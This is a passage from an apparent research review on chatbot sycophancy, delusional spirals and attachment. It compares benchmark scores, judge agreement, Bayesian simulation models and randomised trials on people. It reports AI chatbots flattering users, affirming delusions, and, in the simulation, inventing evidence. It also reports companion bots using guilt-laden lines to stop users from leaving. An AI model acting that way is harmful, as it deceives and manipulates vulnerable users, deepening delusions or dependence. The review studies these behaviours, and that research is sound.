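Singh and colleagues argue that sycophancy and the reinforcement of attachment are related but distinct. For example, a chatbot that accepts a false mathematical claim is sycophantic but does not encourage attachment. Chatbots can also encourage attachment by trying to form a closer bond than the user asked for. Some of these attempts flatter the user and so would count as social sycophancy, but others involve no praise or agreement.

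They did not score sycophancy separately, so their data support the distinction only weakly. The main pattern was that all seven behaviours rose and fell together, which they acknowledge is what one would expect from a single tendency towards sycophancy. A weaker pattern separated encouraging dependency from accepting the role of a person.

DelusionEval compares sycophancy with the more dangerous behaviours more directly, scoring both on conversations from the same 18 people. The table gives the percentage of replies showing each behaviour.

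| Source of replies | Sycophantic | Delusional | Discouraging harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 62 | 86 | 25 |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36 | 50 | 22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21 | 32 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 16 | 63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | 13 | 5 |

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4 have the same sycophancy score, but GPT-5.4 showed half as much delusional behaviour and discouraged harm almost five times as often. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was the least sycophantic of the 16 models and also the least likely to discourage harm. Someone choosing a model by its sycophancy score alone would have picked it. The figures for discouraging harm are based on conversations from only a few people (six for self-harm and four for violence), but a gap between 5% and 63% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

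This is partly because the sycophancy category mixes harmless and dangerous behaviour. Positive affirmation, which appeared in 62% of GPT-5.4's replies and 64% of GPT-4 Turbo's, includes congratulating a user on 30 days without alcohol, which most people would want a chatbot to do. Attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas is more worrying, and GPT-5.4 did that in 7% of replies, compared with 24% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.4 made up the difference largely by summarising the user's messages back to them more often.

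Aquilina and colleagues found a similar problem with three of ELEPHANT's components. They took the last four turns of each conversation, where the danger is greatest, and counted how many replies in a row had shown one kind of sycophancy. They correlated that count with whether the chatbot directed the user to help.

| Kind of sycophancy | Correlation with directing to help, distress only | Correlation with directing to help, distress and delusion |
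|---|---|---|
| Accepting the user's framing | +0.26 | −0.44 |
| Validating the user's feelings | about −0.33 | about −0.33 |
| Hedging instead of clear guidance | +0.18 | +0.42 |

Accepting the user's framing predicted more help for distressed users and less for deluded ones. This makes sense because a chatbot that accepts a user's claim that he can't sleep has a reason to suggest a doctor, but it has no such reason if it accepts his claim that something is keeping him awake so that he can receive a message. ELEPHANT would count uncritical acceptance against the chatbot in both cases.

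Hedging, which also raises an ELEPHANT score, was correlated with more referrals to help in both groups. If hedging causes the referrals, an update that made replies more direct could lower the score and also lead the chatbot to make fewer of them. But the evidence for causation is weak, because the correlations pool six models of very different quality, and a long run of accepted delusions may mostly be a sign of a weak model. Another limitation is that GPT-5.4 did the marking, on a sample of 1,200 replies.

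An advantage of the study's prompt experiment is that the researchers controlled what changed. They had four models assess the user's distress before each reply. For users who were only distressed, this multiplied the odds of a worse harm enablement rating by 0.36, a large improvement. For deluded users, the multiplier was 0.97 (0.36 × 2.69), so there was almost no effect. The confirmation of delusions fell significantly only when the model both checked for a delusion and drafted advice on how to respond. A company that tested the distress assessment only on distressed users would have expected it to protect deluded users too.

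### Agreement among judges and clinicians

Singh and colleagues ran every test with both judges and found that the two often disagreed about the effects of pressure, a problem that most benchmarks would miss. Across all 800 conversations, the judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, high enough for many researchers to accept a language model as a judge. The researchers had planned 24 main comparisons, each testing whether one kind of pressure made one model more likely to reinforce attachment than in the control condition. Sonnet's scores showed such an increase in 22 comparisons, and GPT-5.2's scores in 12. The judges' scores led to opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24, and in 7 of them the estimated effects were in opposite directions.

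The cause was mainly how the judges used the bottom of the scale. Sonnet gave 52.4% of replies a score of 0, compared with only 8.9% for GPT-5.2. If a chatbot's replies are cool in the control condition and slightly warmer under pressure, Sonnet might score them 0 and 1, an increase, while GPT-5.2 scores both 1. The judges can still agree about which chatbots are worst, because a rank correlation compares the order of the scores and not their size. Under the scoring instructions, ordinary empathy towards a distressed user gets a 1 on three of the seven behaviours, but GPT-5.2 seems to have applied this rule to all seven.

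The correlation of 0.80 is also high in large part because different companies' models scored so differently. Within a single model, the judges' correlation averaged 0.47 and was as low as 0.17. Models from the same company scored similarly, so a company comparing two versions of its own chatbot is closer to the single-model case. The ranking of the eight models is therefore fairly reliable, but the measured size of any improvement depends on which judge a company uses. No person rated any of the conversations, so there is no independent way to tell which judge was right.

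For SIM-VAIL, two judge models agreed even more closely, with a correlation of 0.9. The reviewers and editors at *Nature Medicine* wanted stronger evidence from people. According to the peer review file of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, the researchers then recruited 27 medical clinicians online, who gave 491 ratings without knowing which chatbot had written the reply. They found the simulated users' messages realistic (4.14 out of 5 on average). But two clinicians' safety ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41. The judge model's correlation with the clinicians was 0.49.

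The model can agree with individual clinicians better than they agree with one another without judging safety better than a doctor does. If each clinician's rating is the profession's shared view plus random error, any consistent judge that roughly follows the shared view will do this. On that assumption, the model's correlation with the shared view is about 0.77 (0.49 divided by the square root of 0.41), which is respectable. But two language models agree with each other far more than either agrees with a clinician, so a second model's agreement is poor evidence that the first is right.

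Averaging ratings from more clinicians would help if their disagreement is random. The file gives the reliability of one clinician's rating as 0.31, where 1 is perfect. By the standard formula for averaging, reaching 0.8 would take about nine clinicians per reply. But some of the disagreement is probably about substance, and averaging would only hide it. One reviewer pointed out that good therapy for psychosis relies on validating emotions and presenting unusual experiences as normal, and does not aim to challenge beliefs as such. It is hard to judge when sympathy becomes endorsement. The same reviewer noted that most people would reassure a worried friend, but reassurance can maintain obsessive-compulsive disorder.

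People agree more when the question is narrow. In *Lost in Delusion*, five annotators agreed closely on whether a reply directed the user to support (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) and well on whether it confirmed a delusion (0.77), but much less on whether it dismissed the user's emotions (0.27). The annotators were two of the researchers and three computer science students, all trained on the same guide. The high figures therefore show that people can apply the guide consistently, but psychiatrists might have written a different one.

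### Why GPT-4o did better on replay

GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies in DelusionEval (the model behind another 26% is unknown). When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same conversations again, delusional behaviour fell from 86% of the original replies to 50% of the new ones, sycophantic behaviour from 62% to 36%, and facilitation of harm from 12% to 7%.

The researchers had expected each behaviour to become less common in the reruns because of how they chose the conversations. For each behaviour, they looked first at the tenth of conversation stretches in which it was most common. Suppose GPT-4o endorses a user's delusion in half of its replies on average, with some variation by chance. If researchers keep only the stretches in which it did so eight or nine times out of ten, it will do so about five times out of ten in a rerun, even though the model hasn't changed.

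Selection may not account for the whole difference. The original users were talking to a product that may have had a system prompt, memories of earlier conversations, or a different version of GPT-4o, and the replay had none of these. This explanation is plausible because large differences between a company's app and its programming interface have been found elsewhere. Moore and colleagues therefore warn that their test may underestimate how often such behaviour occurs in real use. Replaying stretches picked at random would help separate the explanations. If GPT-4o's replies were still much better than those in the logs, selection could not be the reason.

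Whatever the cause, the original logs are a misleading baseline for measuring progress. Delusional behaviour was 71 percentage points lower with GPT-5.4 than in the original logs, but only 35 points lower than with GPT-4o on the same replay. About half of the apparent improvement therefore appears without a change of model. The remaining 35 points are still a large improvement in how OpenAI's models respond to these conversations.

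### Relevance to harm and prediction of harm

Tests are more relevant when they use the logs of people who reported harm. These conversations contain beliefs and private vocabulary that a researcher or a language model would be unlikely to invent, and the scoring list covers behaviours that occurred around actual harm. A model that endorses delusions in most of these conversations is failing in situations that people have been in, so a bad score is a good reason to investigate the chatbot.

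A good score is harder to interpret. Moore and colleagues caution that strong performance "should not be taken as evidence that a model is clinically safe", partly because the test covers only some kinds of harm. It also draws on few people, and almost 90% of the chatbot messages in the full logs came from GPT-4o. The test therefore mostly covers the ways one model from 2024 went wrong, and a newer model might harm people differently. A replay can also put a model in a position it would never have reached by itself, such as replying to a user's two-hundredth strange idea when it would have challenged the first. Its reply at that point may matter little.

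All 18 people reported harm, so researchers can't tell from the logs which of the chatbot's behaviours contributed to it. The chatbot may have flattered and agreed with thousands of other users in the same way without harming them. To find out, researchers would need comparable logs from people who stayed well.

The tests also can't show that a better reply would have helped, because what the user does is largely fixed in advance. Psychosis-bench uses a script, and DelusionEval uses an old conversation log. In *Lost in Delusion*, the user's distress grows on a preset schedule. CoMPASS instructs its simulated user to have no moments of insight and to keep escalating when the chatbot pushes back. This is a sensible way to put pressure on a chatbot, but a reply that would have brought a real person back to their friends can't do so in the test.

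SIM-VAIL was meant to capture a loop in which the chatbot and the user make each other worse. A reviewer objected that the first version had not demonstrated such a loop, since a chatbot might become riskier as a conversation goes on, however the user responds. The reviewer suggested altering a message partway through to see whether the other side calmed down, and was satisfied after the researchers added experiments in which they intervened in the conversations. Such experiments can show how a simulated user responds to a calmer chatbot, but neither they nor the clinicians' ratings of single messages show whether a person with mania would respond in the same way.

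Aquilina and colleagues state that they measured chatbots' responses, not clinical outcomes, and that a prospective study with clinical oversight would be needed to learn whether those responses make psychosis worse. These five studies provide scores for dozens of models, but none includes the rates of harm among users that a trial-level test would also need.

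## Formal models of how a chatbot's agreement could produce harm

Researchers don't yet have rates of harm to compare with sycophancy scores, but they can calculate how harm would depend on sycophancy if the usual explanation of delusional spirals were correct. On that explanation, a user's unfounded belief and a chatbot's affirmation strengthen each other over a long exchange. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this process mathematically. In the model, a simulated user who reasons perfectly from the chatbot's replies can still become certain of something false.

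### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

The conversation concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out 50% sure of each answer. Each piece of evidence, such as a news headline, has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the wrong one. Each round has four steps.

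1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence.
3. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically. It reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
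4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always reports a random piece of evidence truthfully.

Bayes' rule here takes the form

new odds of "dangerous" = old odds × P(reply if dangerous) / P(reply if safe)

A reply that points to danger is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so it multiplies the odds that they are by 1.5, while a reassuring reply divides those odds by 1.5. If the first four replies all point to danger, the user's belief that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%, 69%, 77% and 84%. Her belief passes 99% once replies pointing to danger outnumber reassuring ones by 12. Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic at that level.

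Her belief also affects which replies she gets:

P(next reply points to danger) = π × her belief + (1 − π) × 0.4

With π at 0.8, this probability is 48% at the start, 70% when she is 77% sure and 87% when she is 99% sure, so a few misleading replies early on can move her most of the way to certainty. With an honest chatbot, it would stay at 40%, and later replies would usually correct her. Her reasoning is valid, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot is honest, so she counts replies that repeat her own opinion as independent evidence.

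Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented random replies at the same rate. It produced fewer spirals at every level, so falsehood alone does not explain the result. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the chatbot supplies examples that fit the user's current hypothesis. Each simulated user grows more confident in her initial hypothesis, but users' beliefs on average come no closer to the truth.

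### Less flattery, true statements and warnings

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. Even at 10% sycophancy, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an honest chatbot. The chance that a user ever passes 99% confidence in a conversation of unlimited length can also be calculated exactly from their settings. The rate within 100 rounds can't be higher than that.

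| Sycophantic replies (π) | Chatbot may invent evidence | Chatbot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 9% | 2% |
| 40% | 25% | 5% |
| 80% | 44% | 12% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and got 44.5% at a sycophancy level of 80%, so most of these spirals happen early.

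Preventing false statements helps a great deal, but a chatbot can still mislead by choosing which evidence to report. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports her claim 64% of the time, and the chatbot can report that one.

Warnings help even more. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and estimates how often from its replies. The trade site PPC Land notes that the axis on the graph of her risk stops at only 1.5%, compared with 60% for the unwarned user. Some of this protection is mathematically guaranteed. If a Bayesian starts at even odds and understands the chatbot correctly, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she considers possible.

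The warned user's risk is highest at moderate levels of flattery. It was significantly above the honest-chatbot baseline from 10% to 50% and declined from 60% upwards, because she easily notices constant flattery and stops trusting the chatbot. Cutting sycophancy from 80% to 40% could therefore slightly increase her risk. A chatbot restricted to true statements misled her more effectively, probably because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

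Real people may not use a warning as she does. Noshin and colleagues quote a Reddit user who describes seeing through the flattery and then accepting it "out of loneliness".

Konigsberg added a conversation between the user and a friend. If the chatbot always flattered the user, the friend ended up, on average, 11.4 percentage points less confident in the truth than if the chatbot had been honest. Warned users passed on roughly 85 to 95% as much of this effect as unwarned users, although almost no warned users were deluded. This comparison makes warnings look less useful than they are, because the friend mostly loses what the user would have learnt from an honest chatbot. Constant flattery leaves unwarned users split evenly between believing the truth and the falsehood, and warned users about 50% confident in the truth, so on average neither group has much true information to share.

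### What the curve implies for a benchmark

In this model, harm does not fall in proportion to sycophancy. Halving π from 80% to 40% reduces the ceiling on catastrophic spirals by a little over two-fifths, while halving it again to 20% reduces what remains by almost two-thirds. A company that started with a very sycophantic chatbot could therefore see its score improve a lot but harm fall less than it had hoped, and conclude too early that the score was useless.

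A false belief stops sustaining itself when sycophancy (π) is low enough, but there is no level below which harm disappears. A user who is convinced that vaccines are dangerous says so in nearly every round. She hears more support than opposition only if π + (1 − π) × 0.4 exceeds 0.5, which means π must be above 1/6, or about 17%. If the chatbot reports only true evidence, the threshold is 5/12, or about 42%. Below the relevant threshold her belief tends to fade, though she may have acted on it by then.

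This level depends on the subject. It would be 37.5% if only 20% of the evidence were misleading, and 9% if 45% were. Someone who believes that a chatbot is secretly conscious will find very little evidence that settles the matter, so even occasional agreement might sustain the belief. No single score is therefore likely to be safe for all topics.

It is also unclear which benchmark figure corresponds to π. Chandra and colleagues cite SycEval for a rough range of 50 to 70%, but Batista and Griffiths report that models in that benchmark changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The 50 to 70% range is far above 1/6 (about 16.7%), while 14.7% is just below it.

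A rival model has a sharper threshold that differs between users. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, multiply the strength of the chatbot's echo by the user's love of flattery. In the simplest version, belief returns to neutral if the product is below a critical value and settles at one of two extremes if it is above. Suppose the critical value is 1 and an update reduces the echo from 1.6 to 1.2. For a user whose love of flattery is 0.8, the product falls from 1.28 to 0.96, so belief now returns to neutral. A user at 1.0 is still above the threshold, and a user at 0.5 was already below it. The average benefit would then depend on how many users are near the threshold, which no test of the chatbot can measure. Ghosh and colleagues didn't fit the model to data, so the threshold comes from their equations and not from evidence about people.

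### Testing the assumptions

The results depend heavily on the starting belief of 50%, and few people begin a conversation thinking there is an even chance they have discovered a new law of physics. Chandra and colleagues report that greater initial confidence in the truth lowers all the rates without changing the pattern between conditions. But the pattern does change for users who start almost certain of the truth, so in this model sycophancy is dangerous mainly to people who are already unsure. If a user gives the falsehood about a 1% chance, her risk of ever becoming more than 99% sure of it is about 9 in 100,000 with an honest chatbot and 2 in a million with one that flatters half the time, because the flattering chatbot mostly agrees with her true belief.

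Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoners as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That seems wrong for the unwarned user, who trusts every reply completely. A person who half ignores the chatbot reasons less perfectly but is safer. Friends and family could also correct the user, and *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that earlier models of these spirals leave out every influence except the chatbot. Other omissions could make the model too optimistic. The same paper describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot adapts its sycophancy to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral.

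The percentages are therefore not forecasts for real users. The model also covers only belief. Chandra and colleagues note that it leaves out excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawal from other people, so it provides no evidence about attachment.

The feedback loop has some support from real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions. It marked each message as endorsing a delusion or not, and estimated how well earlier messages predicted later ones. The chatbot's messages helped to predict the user's, as a feedback loop would require. But the chatbot's own earlier replies had the strongest accumulated influence on it. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, while the user's messages raised the odds by about a quarter.

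If that estimate is right, a chatbot trained to echo users less could still prolong a delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier messages. The evidence is only suggestive, because a conversation that simply stayed on a delusional subject would produce a similar pattern.

### Paths to harm that bypass sycophancy

A chatbot could cause harm without flattering anyone in several ways, including by staying consistent with its earlier replies. A change that blocks one path to harm leaves the others open, as in the diagrams by Fleming and DeMets.

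*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that a chatbot that seems to suffer makes users want to look after it, so leaving feels like abandoning someone. The paper cites an audit which found that all five companion platforms examined used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics kept people talking for longer. A chatbot that begs a user to stay is opposing what the user wants, so a test of agreement might count it as less sycophantic. Short tests could also miss such behaviour. Singh and colleagues cite a benchmark of 14 humanlike behaviours. For nine of them, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn.

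The effect of time spent with a chatbot seems to depend on what people talk about. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study in which five minutes a day of personal conversation shifted people's preferred source of support from humans towards AI, while five minutes a day on impersonal topics changed little. The study did not vary sycophancy, so flattery may have contributed. Shi and colleagues also propose that a chatbot's constant availability and memory of earlier conversations strengthen attachment.

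| Path | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Consistency with its own earlier replies | Statistical pattern in 19 people's logs |
| Role play that turns into belief | Seen in some of the same logs |
| Claims of feeling or need | Longer conversations; harm not shown |
| Personal conversation over weeks | Changed stated preferences; role of flattery unknown |
| Total hours of use | Proposed; little change from impersonal conversation |
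| Memory across sessions | Proposed |
| Constant availability | Proposed |
| Warmth | Raises sycophancy in models; effect on attachment proposed |

If an update reduced flattery but left these features unchanged, the sycophancy score would improve and any harm they cause would continue. Outcomes could get worse if the company then added more memory or emotional appeals to win back users who missed the praise.

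### Warmth as a common cause

Warmth could raise both a chatbot's sycophancy score and the number of users who become attached to it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the first effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style with the same factual content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. The models were then given questions with checkable answers. Some questions included a mistaken belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

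When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. The warm models also made 6.8 points more errors on plain questions, so only about 4 points of the difference reflect additional agreement with the user. The difference in error rates was largest, at 12.1 points, when the user expressed both a wrong belief and an emotion.

Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so warmth, rather than retraining itself, probably caused the damage. The warm models scored almost the same as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, except for the smallest model, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

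Suppose warmth also makes users more attached. Warm chatbots would then have higher sycophancy scores and more attached users, even if flattery had no effect on attachment. In that case, a company could lower a warm chatbot's score by teaching it to correct mistakes about capital cities, but its users would be just as attached as before. Ibrahim and colleagues studied models and not their users, so warmth's effect on attachment remains a hypothesis. They also caution that deployed systems may use more sophisticated training.

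### Harms from the correction itself

The results for cold training suggest that making a chatbot less friendly is an easy way to protect its score, but lonely users might lose something they value. De Freitas cites experiments in which companion chatbots temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent their suicide. The survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group. Another study found that texting a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, but making chatbots less comforting would not by itself give lonely users a person to text.

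Abrupt changes to a chatbot can also hurt people who are already attached to it. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts from before and after two updates, Replika's removal of erotic role play and OpenAI's move to GPT-5. Both updates led to a backlash, and after Replika's, posts showed more sadness and more language indicating poor mental health. In both communities, such language was more common among people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner. Neither update changed only sycophancy, and forum users may not be typical. Still, an update could plausibly prevent new attachments while distressing users who are already attached, and a sycophancy score would not measure either effect.

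Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting delusions is often ineffective, but they analyze only a chatbot's endorsements, not its corrections. A chatbot that bluntly rejected every strange belief would score very well on a sycophancy benchmark, but its users might hold their delusions as firmly as before.

Users can also leave for a more agreeable product, though the evidence for this is indirect. In an experiment by Batista and Griffiths, 16.1% of participants who received random examples failed to give a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples confirmed their guesses. This suggests that people tolerate agreement better, although dropping out of a short paid task is not the same as changing chatbots.

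If enough users switched to a more flattering competitor, a real improvement in one chatbot could increase the total harm. Suppose 4% of a company's vulnerable users develop harmful dependence each year, and an update halves that to 2%. If those who leave face a 10% annual risk with the competitor, the total number of cases rises once more than a quarter of the vulnerable users leave. The company would still record a halved rate among its remaining users.

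## Randomised experiments on people

Researchers can use experiments on people to test whether flattery changes users as assumed in the formal models. They randomly assign participants to a more or less flattering chatbot and compare the groups afterwards. In these trials, flattery has made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel and more eager to use the chatbot again. The effects over several weeks are small, and researchers did not count cases of delusion or harmful attachment in any of the trials.

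### A single conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues published three experiments with preregistered analyses in *Science* in March 2026, involving 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved.

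The table gives the effect of affirmation in points on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) |
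| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about them and had already made up their minds. Even then, affirmation raised people's belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 10%. The messages people wrote to the other person come closest to measuring behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people who received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received affirming ones. Affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the results.

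A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making a chatbot sound colder without changing the content of its advice would therefore probably not prevent these effects. The experiment doesn't settle whether warmth makes people attached over time, because each participant read only one reply. People trusted a reply more when they were told it came from a human, but it influenced their judgement no more than the same reply labelled as AI.

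The title of the *Science* paper says that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence". The evidence for this is mostly that participants trusted the affirming chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. These are proximal outcomes. A person can plan to ask a chatbot about their next quarrel without giving up any friends, and the researchers did not follow participants to see whether they used it again.

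Unusually, Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral comparison group. They compared affirming replies with disapproving ones because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Disapproving replies may therefore account for some of the difference by making people less sure of themselves. In the live chat, the affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do, so the experiment roughly shows what would happen if a company replaced an ordinary chatbot with one that disapproves of what users have done. Companies that want to reduce flattery are unlikely to go that far.

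### Three weeks of advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) mainly compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to affirm users' views in the sycophantic version. For the neutral version, GPT-4o drafted a reply without such instructions, and a second step removed any remaining validating language.

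These studies report most effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals. At *d* = 0.2, usually considered small, the average person in the higher-scoring group ranks at about the 58th percentile of the other group.

Several short studies came first. In a survey of 228 people, participants wanted emotional support and validation much more from people close to them than from an AI. Another 391 people then discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic version rated it higher for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and validation (*d* = 0.73), but no higher for practical advice. In a further experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly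 that they had talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). People who feel that way might not go on to talk to a friend, but the experiment ended too soon to test this.

The main trial lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. They chose from 16 topics, all involving behaviour that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical validation is more likely to do harm on such topics, so the effects may be larger than in a typical mix of conversations.

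Only one of the four primary outcomes clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group (*d* = 0.19). The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them, in intellectual humility, or in how favourably they compared themselves with the average person.

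Participants in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). Ibrahim and colleagues had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs confirmation. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (*d* = −0.03), so after three weeks there was no sign that participants were withdrawing from their relationships. The three chatbots also did not differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing.

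To find out why preferences shifted, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of the effect on where people would seek advice, the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48% and positive mood for 34%. These add up to 141%, so they overlap and aren't separate shares of the effect. The researchers also didn't randomise how understood people felt, so something else, such as how open a person was with the chatbot, could have affected both that feeling and their preference for its advice.

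The effect on social satisfaction was instead linked to the gap between how well people felt their friends understood them and how well they felt the chatbot did. That gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group, and it accounted for 41% of the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that a sycophantic chatbot makes human company less satisfying by comparison. This is plausible, but it rests on the same kind of correlation.

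They also tested whether people became less satisfied because the chatbot had turned them against their friends. In a separate experiment, 1,099 people had one conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral one did. Although blaming the other person isn't the same as feeling in the right, this result suggests that disapproval may have produced much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found. Similarly, in the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one.

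### Opinions, and a comparison with benchmark scores

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. People who talked with sycophantic chatbots developed more extreme and more certain attitudes. According to PsyPost, the chatbots also inflated people's sense of being better than average, and people enjoyed them because they were validating. Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind when they compared three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot to three weeks with a neutral one.

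Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the same chatbots on benchmarks and on people, so their study is especially relevant to surrogate endpoints. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no added instructions, one instructed to put accuracy above agreement (which they call "objective"), one instructed to be mildly sycophantic and one instructed to be strongly sycophantic. They randomly assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with it.

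| Version | Accepted the user's framing (ELEPHANT) | Correct after repeated pressure (TruthfulQA) | Discussions that changed a person's opinion | Discussions that lowered a person's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | 36% | 14% |
| No added instructions | 50% | 60% | 38% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | 39% | 10% |

Both benchmarks rank the four versions in the intended order of sycophancy, but the effects on participants did not follow that order. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version, and their confidence fell least often with the version that had no added instructions, which was the second least sycophantic.

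The objective version produced the clearest result. Its users had about five times the odds of losing confidence compared with users of the version without added instructions (odds ratio 5.1, 1.9 to 13.6), although the overall comparison of the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. They moved to a stronger opinion in 19% of discussions, compared with 26 to 28% for the other versions. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if a less agreeable chatbot made people reconsider.

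These null results are weak evidence, because only about 50 people used each version. Reliably detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 takes about 400 people per group. Rathje and colleagues had more than 3,000 participants, so they had a much better chance of detecting a change in opinions.

Even so, the results show that a difference in benchmark scores may be a poor guide to the effect on people. The strongly sycophantic version's accuracy under pressure was 51 percentage points lower than that of the version with no added instructions, but the researchers found no significant difference in how participants rated the chatbot or how often their opinions changed. The objective version's accuracy was only 22 points higher than that of the version with no added instructions, yet participants rated it substantially lower. A company that used the benchmark to predict users' reactions would have wrongly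 expected the sycophantic version to change them more than the objective one.

In a second experiment, 198 people used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written to complain about the wrong headphones. Those with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts and those with the mildly sycophantic version added about 7, but the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably. The task was fairly easy, and a harder one might have shown more benefit from criticism. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help kept novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

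### Preference for the flattering version

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots for three turns each, without labels and in random order, and asked which one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, well above the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

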